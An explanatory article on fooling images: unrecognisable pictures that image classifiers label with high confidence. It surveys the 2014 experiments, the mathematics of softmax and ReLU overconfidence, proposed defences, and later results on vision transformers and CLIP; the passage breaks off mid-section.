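# Do confident errors on unrecognisable images matter for image classifiers in use?

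## What is a fooling image, and how did researchers find them?

A fooling image is a picture that people cannot recognise but that an image classifier labels, with high confidence, as a familiar object. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) introduced the name and showed that a computer search could produce such pictures for most of the objects a leading network of the time had learned to label. Classifiers sort photographs, check faces and help steer cars, so the finding raised the possibility of harm wherever a classifier takes images from a camera.

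### What a classifier returns

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes taken from its training data. MNIST, a collection of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits, has ten classes. The 2012 edition of ImageNet has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, including starfish, school buses and many breeds of dog.

For each picture the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. A function named the softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. If $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, the softmax output for that class is

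$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the largest number becomes the label, and that number is the confidence, here 67%. Since the outputs must sum to one over the listed classes, the network has no output for "none of these" unless its builders add a class for it. The closest substitute is an even spread across the classes, which is 0.1% each for 1,000 classes.

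A model's confidence may not match its chance of being right. Engineers call a model calibrated when the two agree, so that predictions made at 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. Early studies found that networks were overconfident, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer models tended to be underconfident on familiar data. Calibration is an average over a collection of pictures, so it guarantees nothing about a single picture of a kind not in the collection.

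Software usually acts on confidence by comparing it with a threshold. For example, Rekognition, a commercial image-recognition service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), returns only labels with at least 50% confidence unless the customer sets another figure, according to AWS's *minConfidence* documentation. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* explains that customers can also choose to send only predictions below a threshold to human reviewers. Rekognition's check that a live person is in front of the camera produces a score from 0 to 100, and the customer chooses the cut-off, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness*. If a system's review threshold is 80%, a reviewer will see a wrong label at 55% confidence but not one at 99%, which the system will use without review.

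### Four kinds of input that lead to errors

Several sorts of picture can produce a wrong label, and they differ in origin and in what a person would make of them.

- Fooling image: an image that someone makes by search or optimisation, which people cannot recognise and a classifier labels with high confidence. Slate's *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can’t Tell What’s in These Simple Pictures* (2015) shows a block of black and yellow bars that a network labelled a school bus with more than 99% confidence.
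- Uninformative frame: a camera frame that shows little or nothing of the scene because of glare, dirt, darkness or a fault, with nobody intending it. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, describe how a faulty shutter can turn a vehicle camera's picture entirely black or entirely white.
- Natural error: a wrong label on an unaltered photograph whose content a person can recognise. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected photographs of a swimming alligator that classifiers labelled a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.
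- Small-perturbation adversarial example: a correctly classified image that someone changes slightly so that the classifier gives another label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made changes too small to notice to a varied set of photographs, after which AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, labelled every one of the altered pictures they displayed an ostrich.

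Somebody has to make both fooling images and small-perturbation examples, and writers often call both "adversarial examples", but researchers search for them differently. Szegedy and colleagues began with a photograph $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier assign $l$ to $x + r$. The altered picture still had to look like the original. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent theoretical treatment of this problem. A search for a fooling image can begin with static or a blank picture and make any change that raises the classifier's confidence, because the result doesn't have to stay close to a photograph.

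### The search

The first version of *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* went online on 5 December 2014, a year after Szegedy and colleagues had published their result. Nguyen and Clune, at the University of Wyoming, and Yosinski, at Cornell University, had hoped that searching for images that a network classified with high confidence would produce recognisable pictures of the classes.

The researchers used two ready-made networks, LeNet and a version of AlexNet. LeNet was trained on the MNIST digits and got 0.94% of test digits wrong. The AlexNet version was trained on ImageNet, and its first choice was wrong on 42.6% of test photographs. These results are old enough that 42.6% was then close to the best error rate for a publicly available network.

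They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which imitates natural selection by repeatedly keeping the best candidates, altering them at random and testing the results. Their variant, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive of the best image found so far for each class. At every step, the program picks an image from the archive, mutates it and runs the network on the result. The new image replaces the archived image for any class in which it scores higher. A mutated copy of a poor starfish image can therefore become the best school bus image so far, and one run can cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once. The search needs the network's output scores but no knowledge of its internal workings.

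Nguyen and colleagues ran this search with two encodings, meaning two ways of writing an image down as a list of things to mutate.

The direct encoding stores the pixels themselves. An MNIST image has one grey value for each of its 28 × 28 pixels, and an ImageNet image has three colour values for each of its 256 × 256 pixels, or close to 200,000 values. Every value starts as random noise. Each value initially has a 10% chance of changing at each mutation, and that chance halves every 1,000 generations. The resulting images look like television static.

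The indirect encoding stores each image as a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that computes each pixel's colour from its position. A single mutation to the network can change the whole picture. A Gaussian function of the horizontal position gives left-right symmetry, and a sine function of the vertical position gives repeating bands, so images encoded this way tend to have stripes, grids and curves. The encoding can also produce recognisable images, so it does not explain why a search would end in unrecognisable ones. On the website PicBreeder, where visitors choose which images survive, people had bred pictures that they named after objects, and the ImageNet network often gave those pictures related labels.

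A third method, gradient ascent, does use the network's internals. The program starts with the average ImageNet picture plus faint noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the softmax output for a chosen class. It then shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises that output, and repeats the process until confidence reaches 99.99%.

### What the searches produced

In fewer than 50 generations, every run with the direct encoding produced unrecognisable images that the digit network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. Pattern-coded images took only a few generations to reach the same level. They had more strokes than the directly encoded images, which looked like static, and some features recurred across runs. Images that the network labelled 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those it labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal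 bar in the lower half.

One possible explanation was that MNIST is small and LeNet had fitted it too closely. Searches on ImageNet tested that idea, and the results depended heavily on the encoding. After 20,000 generations, the pixel-coded images had a median confidence of 21.59% across the 1,000 classes, although for 45 classes the search found static that scored 99% or higher. Pattern-coded images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

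For comparison with that last figure, *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports that the network's median confidence was 60.3% on the 50,000 real photographs in the ImageNet validation set. The median was 86.7% where the label was right and 33.7% where it was wrong, so a confidence threshold would have caught many of the mistakes on these photographs. The same threshold would have missed the typical pattern-coded fooling image, which scored as high as a photograph that the network had labelled correctly.

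The low median for static is weak evidence that the ImageNet network resisted such pictures, because random mutation of 200,000 separate numbers was a poor way to find high-scoring ones. Gradient ascent, which also changes pixels one by one, reached 99.99% confidence for the 20 classes that Nguyen and colleagues displayed, and its pictures were again mostly unrecognisable. When the researchers added terms that favoured smoother images, the pictures became easier to recognise and the average confidence dropped somewhat, to 98.6% in the mildest version.

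The search for pattern-coded images generally succeeded, but it struggled to reach high confidence in any of ImageNet's many dog and cat classes. Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations. The network was trained on more images of dogs and cats, so it may have learned them better. Alternatively, a pattern that raised the score for one spaniel class may also have raised the score for another, and because softmax outputs share a fixed total, neither could come near 100%.

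Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, thought the search methods were more elaborate than necessary. They pointed out that engineers had worried about "rubbish class" inputs, which belong to none of a model's categories, long before anyone called them fooling images. They fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a digit classifier. It gave some digit more than 50% confidence on 98.35% of them, and its average confidence on those mistakes was 92.8%. Fooling small networks therefore required no search, though they allowed that ImageNet might be different. Classifiers also tended to assign random noise to a few classes, while Nguyen and colleagues had attempted the harder task of producing an image for any class they chose.

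### How unrecognisable the images were

Many pattern-coded images contain something of their class. The "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of the animal, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. To test what the repetition contributed, Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the repeated elements, and in many images confidence fell a little. They inferred that the network had learned parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects, since a real remote control does not have endless buttons. *Images that fool computer vision raise security concerns* (Steele, 2015) reports Yosinski's explanation that in training the network had learned what distinguishes a fire truck from the other classes, which is less than one would need to draw a fire truck. Explaining why this leads to near certainty rather than low confidence requires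 looking at the mathematics of classifiers.

Psychologists later tested the claim that people could not recognise the pictures. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 of the pattern-coded images, each with the network's label and a random label, and asked which label the machine had chosen. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also did better than chance on the images that looked like static. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human and machine judgements overlap more than the word "unrecognisable" implies.

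Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found little agreement between people and the network. When people had to choose among all 48 labels, they agreed with the network on about 10% of images, against a chance level of 2%. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. In a new experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used images that the network had labelled with more than 99% confidence. For each image, they offered people four labels that all suited its colours and shapes, such as "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for a glowing orange curve. Agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

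The second analysis better indicates how a fooling image would look to a bystander. Most of these images would look like abstract patterns to someone without a list of candidate labels, though people can often see why a label fits once they are told it. A few of the images, such as one of a chain-link fence, simply depict their class.

### Transfer, ensembles and retraining

Fooling images would matter less if each worked only on the network it was evolved against, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether they also misled other networks. Two copies of the ImageNet network that differed only in their random starting values gave the same label to 64.4% of the images on average, but both were at least 99% confident on only 6.1%. Networks of different designs agreed less often. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, a newer and more accurate network, and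 GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. With 1,000 classes to choose from, that is far more agreement than chance would produce. Still, roughly four in five images did not get the intended label from the other design, and these figures count matching labels at any level of confidence.

They next tested whether a committee of networks would be safer. They averaged the scores of three networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet) and ran the search against the average. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median confidence across all classes was 65.2%. CaffeNet is closely related to AlexNet, so the committee was less varied than three unrelated networks would be. The median was lower than for a single network, but the search also ran for 1,000 fewer generations.

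The researchers tried retraining as the remaining defence. They added a new class to the training data for fooling images, using pattern-coded examples that had fooled the first network. They then trained a second network on the enlarged dataset and ran the search again.

On MNIST they did this until they had fifteen successive networks, by which point fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. This did not help, as the median confidence on newly evolved images rose and fell from network to network, with a low of 72.52% for the fourth, and was 99.15% for the fifteenth.

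On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7% without changing accuracy on ordinary photographs. The researchers had to supply 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as a normal class has, because retraining with a smaller share had no effect. They also found a likely reason for the improvement, which is that the network had learned to recognise the style of one image generator. When they showed it 70 recognisable PicBreeder images of a type it had not been trained on, it put 45 of them in the new class. This is a useful defence against that generator, but the tests used only pattern-coded images, so they give little reason to expect protection against static or images made by gradient ascent.

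In a later interview, NVIDIA's *Harnessing the Caffe Framework for Deep Visualization*, the three researchers said that none of their attempts to make networks immune had worked. That is fair if the standard is immunity, but it understates the large drop in the ImageNet experiment.

### The harms the researchers suggested

Nguyen and colleagues ended by describing how people might exploit such errors. An intruder might defeat a security camera that relies on face or voice recognition by presenting noise in place of a face, a fingerprint or a voice, and people nearby might not notice anything wrong. The owner of a web page might add background patterns that visitors ignore but that lead an image-based search engine to rank the page under a false topic. They also named driverless cars as a safety-critical use in which exploits could be harmful, but did not describe a particular attack.

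Press coverage included more examples of applications that might be affected. Yosinski told Steele that malicious pages could use the images to get past "safe search" filters, and Clune told Slate's interviewer that face recognition used exactly the same technology and had exactly the same weakness. Fred Schneider, a computer security specialist at Cornell, mentioned advertising systems and software an intelligence agency might use to flag suspicious activity.

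The group had not tested any of these scenarios. Their experiments passed image files directly to stand-alone classifiers of digits and everyday objects. None of those networks recognised faces, ranked web pages or drove a car. The search-engine trick is close to the experiments because it needs only an uploaded file. The security camera and the car add a lens, changing light and other processing steps between sensor and decision. In one such step, other software may have to find an object before a classifier receives it.

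A colleague, Dileep George, came closest to testing the images with a camera when he pointed a phone's image-recognition app at fooling images on a laptop screen. The app mislabelled them too. In the NVIDIA interview, the researchers took this as a sign that the images still work when the angle, lighting, lens and network change. They didn't say how many images George tried, how many fooled the app or how confident it was, so the episode shows that fooling images can work through a camera but not how often they do.

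## Why can a classifier be almost certain about a picture that shows nothing?

A classifier can be highly confident about a meaningless picture mainly because its softmax output depends only on how far one class's score is above the others, and in many networks that gap grows as an input moves away from the training data.

### A comparison among the listed classes

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_k}$ makes the comparison visible:

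$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-(z_k - z_j)}}$$

The right-hand side contains only differences between logits, so logits of −98, −99 and −100 give the same 67% confidence as the earlier example of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which might have indicated that the picture resembles none of the three classes, and still divides 100% among them.

The exponential also turns modest leads into near certainty. With two classes, a lead of 1 gives 73% confidence, a lead of 5 gives 99.3% and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give this as the reason networks seldom spread their output evenly over the classes when the input contains none of them.

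Ordinary training does not correct this. Every training picture belongs to some class, and the classifier estimates only $p(y|x)$, the probability of label $y$ given picture $x$. It does not estimate $p(x)$, how likely such a picture is to turn up at all. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs. The network may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane happens to have a feature that separates the two animals.

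A 28 × 28 picture with 256 grey levels can take about $10^{1888}$ different forms. An MNIST classifier is trained on 60,000 examples, but it divides all the possible pictures among ten digits. The leading hypothesis in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* was that each class gets a much larger region than its training pictures occupy, so a synthetic image can lie deep inside a class's region, far from any boundary or natural image. This explains why such images can exist, but not why confidence is high in the empty parts of a region rather than moderate.

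### Early tests with random noise

Goodfellow and colleagues found that their digit network gave confident answers to nearly all samples of random noise. To find out why, they first replaced the softmax with ten separate outputs, each giving its own digit a probability between 0 and 1, so that the network could reject all ten. The share of samples on which some digit passed 50% fell to 68%, but the average confidence on those was still 87.9%. Having to choose one of the ten digits therefore explains only part of the problem.

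A softmax classifier with no hidden layers gave confident answers to 59.8% of the samples, so depth was not the cause either. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose scores fall as an input moves away from stored reference points, gave confident answers to none. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the cause is linearity, because a linear score keeps rising as long as the input moves in a favourable direction. However, RBF networks cope badly with ordinary variation in pictures, and the group's attempts to train deep versions ended with high error on the training data.

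A single calculated step could also make the network assign noise to a chosen class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network labelled none of the plain noise "airplane". After one step in the direction that raised the airplane score, it labelled 24.7% of the samples "airplane". The average success rate across all ten classes was 75.3%.

The digit test has a weakness. The noise values came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, whereas the digits' pixel values lie between 0 and 1. About two-thirds of the noise values would fall outside that range, so most of the pixels in each noise picture had values that no image file could hold.

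Hendrycks and Gimpel ran similar tests and also recorded the average confidence on natural errors. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Training set | Mean confidence on Gaussian noise | Mean confidence on natural errors | Chance that a random test picture scores above random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91% | 86% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77% | 80% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77% | 66% | 88% |

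For two of the three networks, noise scored higher on average than a real picture with a wrong label. But test pictures as a whole usually scored above noise, so a high threshold would reject much of the noise, along with some real pictures. Such a threshold would help somewhat against accidental noise, but less against a fooling image made to clear it.

### The theorem on ReLU networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) formalised the linearity argument as a theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0, t)$ for an input $t$, and the usual convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers.

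For almost any input $x$, if we multiply all its values by a number $a$, the network's confidence in one of its classes tends to 1 as $a$ grows without limit. This theorem requires one mild condition, that no two classes have scores that respond identically to every pixel.

The proof begins with the fact that each ReLU is either off, with output zero, or on, in which case it passes its input through unchanged. For a fixed pattern of on and off units the whole network reduces to an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant:

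$$f(x) = Vx + b$$

Each pattern applies within one region of the input space. The regions have flat sides, are convex and are finite in number.

The inputs $ax$ all lie on a ray that starts at zero, the all-black picture, and runs through $x$. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot come back to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must at some point enter one that it never leaves. Beyond that point a single affine function gives all the scores. If $v_k$ is the row of $V$ that belongs to class $k$, the lead of class $k$ over class $j$ is

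$$z_k - z_j = a\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (b_k - b_j)$$

Let $k$ be the class with the largest value of $v_k \cdot x$. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $a$, apart from a constant, so every exponential in the denominator of the rearranged softmax formula shrinks towards zero and $p_k$ tends to 1. The theorem is limited to "almost any" input because two classes could tie for the largest value, but the set of such inputs has zero volume.

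Suppose the three logits along some ray are $0.03a$, $0.01a$ and 0. At $a = 10$ they are 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the confidence is about 39%, little more than an even split. Scaling up the same pattern, with no other change, raises the confidence to 84% at $a = 100$ and 99.995% at $a = 500$.

A common way to soften a classifier's confidence is to divide all its logits by a constant, the temperature. In the example, a temperature of 10 only means that confidence reaches 99.995% at $a = 5{,}000$ instead of $a = 500$. Hein and colleagues concluded that adjusting a ReLU network's outputs after training cannot remove the effect. They also proved that an RBF network's confidence approaches an even split between the classes far from its training data, so the effect depends on the classifier's architecture.

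### How far the theorem applies to real pictures

A real picture cannot be arbitrarily bright. Once its values are on a scale from 0 to 1, every possible picture lies inside a box, and the ray leaves that box before the theorem's guarantee applies, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem explains a tendency, but experiments are needed to show whether that tendency is strong enough to matter inside the box.

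They tested this by multiplying random noise until their networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They then limited every pixel value to the valid range to make valid pictures. The networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them.

Some of these pictures would have looked nearly white, with scattered specks, rather than like static. At the median multiplier for SVHN, about 96% of the values would be at full brightness. Such a picture is closer to an overexposed camera frame than to a typical fooling image. Hein and colleagues used no camera frames, so the result is only weak evidence that uninformative frames could also receive high confidence.

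Many newer networks, including most vision transformers, contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values in a layer to a standard average and spread. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that the logits then stay bounded, so confidence cannot tend to 1 as the theorem describes. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a related result for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. They show that one such layer keeps the expected output bounded however far the input is from the data. Without one, there is always some training set for which the output grows without limit.

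Layer normalisation removes the theorem's guarantee of overconfidence, but a network that uses it can still be overconfident. Even when logits are bounded, a lead of 10 is enough for 99.995% confidence.

### Training a network to be unsure

Hein and colleagues proposed changing the training instead. Their method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), shows the network equal numbers of real pictures and noise pictures. It minimises

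$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(y_i, f(x_i)) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|u - Z\|_\infty \le 0.3}\ \max_k \log p_k(u)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels on real pictures. In the second term, $Z$ is a noise picture, made by shuffling the pixels of a training picture or drawing them at random and then blurring the result. The program changes each pixel of $Z$ by up to 0.3 to find the nearby picture $u$ on which the network is most confident, and training then lowers that confidence. Each $u$ is a simple kind of fooling image. A variant called CEDA needs less computation because it uses the noise pictures without the search.

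On CIFAR-10 the three kinds of training gave these average confidences:

| Input | Standard | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Blurred noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise after a search for high confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

With ten classes, 10% is an even split, so both methods did as well as possible on noise. Only ACET withstood the search, and it didn't raise the error rate on ordinary test pictures (8.44%, against 8.87% for standard training). But ACET made no difference on clear photographs of things outside the ten classes, as the last row shows.

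ACET did not remove the effect in the theorem either. On CIFAR-10, scaled-up noise still reached 99.9% confidence, though the median multiplier needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3. When the noise images were clipped to valid pixel values, the share above 95% confidence fell to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 but only to 50.2% on SVHN. The searches also stayed close to noise, so they give little information about the evolved striped and gridded images.

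Another approach is to add the missing "none of these" class. The retraining experiments in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* did this with an ordinary extra class, but the logit of such a class grows no faster than the others, so another class can overtake it far from the data. Rashid and colleagues designed an extra class, in a method they named PreLoad, whose logit always wins in the end. If $G(x)$ is the list of features that the network computes just before its final layer, the extra logit is

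$$z_{\text{extra}} = w \cdot G(x)^2 + b$$

where the program squares each feature separately and all the weights in $w$ are positive. The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features and the extra one grows with their square. In the earlier example, one could add an extra logit of $0.0001a^2 - 5$. At $a = 10$ and $a = 100$ it barely changes the confidence of 39% and 84%. At $a = 500$ it reaches 20 against the leading class's 15, and that class falls from 99.995% to 0.7%.

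Rashid and colleagues proved that with this addition no ordinary class can approach 100% confidence as an input is scaled up without limit. They also proved that in ReLU networks the extra class gets the highest confidence when an input is scaled up far enough in almost every direction. They tested this on noise multiplied by 10,000. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, standard networks accepted more than 99% of the noise and PreLoad accepted none.

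The guarantee made little difference on unfamiliar pictures with valid pixel values. For CIFAR-10, the standard network accepted 51.1% of them, PreLoad 6.0% and a network with an ordinary extra class 5.7%. The last two had both trained their extra class on the same 300,000 miscellaneous images, which probably explains most of their improvement over the standard network. Such training can still miss pictures that resemble a known class. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, it correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

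### Would a model of $p(x)$ expose fooling images?

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suggested using a generative model as a more general fix. Such a model learns what its training pictures look like as well as how to label them, so it can estimate $p(x)$. The system could then discount the classifier's label for any picture with a very low $p(x)$. They could not test the idea in 2014 because generative models did not yet work well on collections as varied as ImageNet.

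Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the proposal four years later, on smaller pictures, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, and found the reverse of what it requires. They trained Glow, a model that can calculate $p(x)$ exactly, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then measured the likelihood of house numbers from SVHN. They expressed likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each pixel value, so a lower figure means a more likely picture. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46 and house numbers averaged 2.39. Glow therefore gave the unfamiliar house numbers the higher likelihood, by about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in a picture.

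Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five copies of Glow did not help. The effect ran in one direction only, since a model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 pictures a lower likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to contrast. When two collections have about the same average picture, the difference in their expected log-likelihood is approximately

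$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{H\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

Here $p^*$ is the training collection, $q$ is the foreign one, and $\Sigma$ is the spread of pixel values in each. $H$ is the curvature of the model's log-likelihood, which is negative near a peak. House numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 pictures, so the bracket is also negative and the product is positive. The derivation is exact only for a simplified version of Glow and close to the average picture, but it led to the prediction, which experiments confirmed, that fading pictures towards grey would raise their likelihood.

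A check on $p(x)$ would easily reject random noise but could accept a blank camera frame as normal. Random noise took 15.77 bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher $p(x)$. A uniform grey picture took 0.59, less than any collection of real photographs Nalisnick and colleagues tried, and a uniform black one was similarly likely under a model trained on pictures of clothing. They did not test evolved fooling images, but many of those consist of smooth, regular patterns, which a model that favours simple pictures might also accept.

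Li and colleagues consider the proposal mistaken in principle. Deciding whether a picture is foreign requires comparing its probability among foreign pictures with its probability among familiar ones, $p(x|\text{foreign})/p(x)$, and $p(x)$ alone is not enough to determine that ratio. Suppose familiar inputs cluster around 0 on a line and foreign ones around 2. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same low density, though −2 is almost certainly familiar and 2 is more likely foreign. They also found that a diffusion transformer, a much newer type of image generator, could fail badly at the task.

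Others think the fault lies in applying the method to raw pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, calculated likelihood on the features of a pre-trained network instead, and matched the leading detection methods. Researchers still disagree about the cause of the original failure. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes one camp that blames low-level features shared by unrelated image collections and another that blames errors in the models' estimates. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five families of correction proposed since 2019, including methods that adjust for how simple a picture is.

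## Do current vision models still make this mistake?

Researchers can still find fooling images for newer classifiers, and one vision transformer was easier to fool than AlexNet. Models vary widely in how they respond to junk images that nobody has optimised to fool them, such as noise, a blank picture or a photograph of the wrong subject.

A classifier might give low confidence to nearly all static and still give 99% to a few rare pixel arrangements. A search can find those arrangements, but a dirty lens or a broken sensor will almost never produce one. Successful searches therefore help us judge what an attacker could do, but to judge the risk of accidents we need to know how the classifier typically responds to unrecognisable images.

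### Repeating the 2014 search on newer networks

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) ran both original evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two later ImageNet networks: ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer from 2020. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and computes how each patch relates to the others.

They also tried a simpler method, in which a program starts with an all-black picture and sets one randomly chosen colour channel of one random pixel to a random value. The program keeps the change if confidence in the chosen class rises, and otherwise discards it. It repeats this 50,000 times for each class and needs only the network's output scores.

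The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 classes. The longer searches allowed 50,000 queries per class, compared with 2,000 for patterns and 8,000 for pixels in the 2014 settings.

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, 2014 settings | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Patterns, longer search | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Pixels, 2014 settings | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
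| Pixels, longer search | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| One pixel at a time | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

AlexNet's low score on static in 2014 was due to a short search, and a longer one raised it to 99.9%. The search reached near certainty on ViT-B/16 without extra time, despite the model's layer normalisation. The evolutionary searches were least successful on ResNet-50, but the single-pixel method still reached a median confidence of 98.0% on it. That method failed on some classes for the two convolutional networks, and the mean confidence for those networks was only 75% and 80%.

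The single-pixel images are black except for 1% to 4% of their pixels. Each of those dots is there because it raised the score, so the experiment gives no reason to expect high confidence on a real dark camera frame, even though sensor noise may make one look similar.

Gupta and colleagues also retested the defence of adding a class for fooling images. With three times as many steps, the single-pixel search still reached at least 97% on all three retrained networks. The pattern search on AlexNet fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%, whereas retraining in 2014 had cut it to 11.7%. Unlike the 2014 experiment, however, theirs adjusted only the final layer of each network, so the result is stronger evidence against that method than against retraining a whole network. Adjusting only the final layer did work in one case, cutting the median for pixel-coded images on ResNet-50 from 79.5% to 2.6%.

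### Models that match pictures to captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of classes. One network turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, another turns a caption $c$ into a list $f(c)$ of the same length, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x, c) = \frac{g(x) \cdot f(c)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|f(c)\|}$$

A score of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation, though in practice even a good match scores about 0.3. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption for each class and picks the caption with the highest score for the image.

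Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for a single image that CLIP would match to many captions. Their program started from random pixels and repeatedly adjusted them to raise the lowest caption score. The resulting unrecognisable image scored 0.54 or 0.55 for the titles of ten famous paintings, while the paintings themselves scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles. Random noise scored no more than 0.18, about the same as a painting paired with the wrong title.

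Another image, made for 25 ImageNet classes, outscored 99.92% of the real photographs of those classes in the validation set. A search without access to the model's internals still produced an image that outscored 97.92% of them.

Freiberger and colleagues connect this weakness to the "modality gap". CLIP's training leaves pictures and captions in somewhat separate regions of the shared space, which limits how close a real photograph can come to its caption, and an image unlike any photograph can come closer. Shifting the two regions towards each other reduced the problem but did not remove it. The existing image for 25 classes then beat only 3.2% of photographs, but a new search against the shifted model found an image that beat 63.2%.

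These images threaten image search more than classification. In a search for one title, the image would rank above the real painting. But if a classifier applied a softmax across the ten titles, their nearly equal scores would split the confidence between them. To fool the classifier, an image would have to score higher for one title than for the others.

Freiberger and colleagues also succeeded against BLIP and SigLIP, two newer models of this type. In those tests, they started with existing pictures and changed each pixel value by at most 15 levels out of 255. The results still resemble the original pictures, so they are not fooling images in the strict sense.

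### Why images made against robust classifiers look like something

Adversarial training is the main defence against small-perturbation examples, and it also affects what a search for fooling images finds. Ordinary training minimises the average loss $L(x, y)$ on pictures $x$ with labels $y$. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst small change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

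$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

A simplified calculation shows why this matters. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose each value affects the lead of "zebra" over the other classes with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting every value by 0.01 in the direction that favours "zebra" makes a change too slight to see, but it raises the lead by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15, which is enough for near certainty. A search can therefore reach a high score by combining many small changes, without producing an image that looks anything like a zebra.

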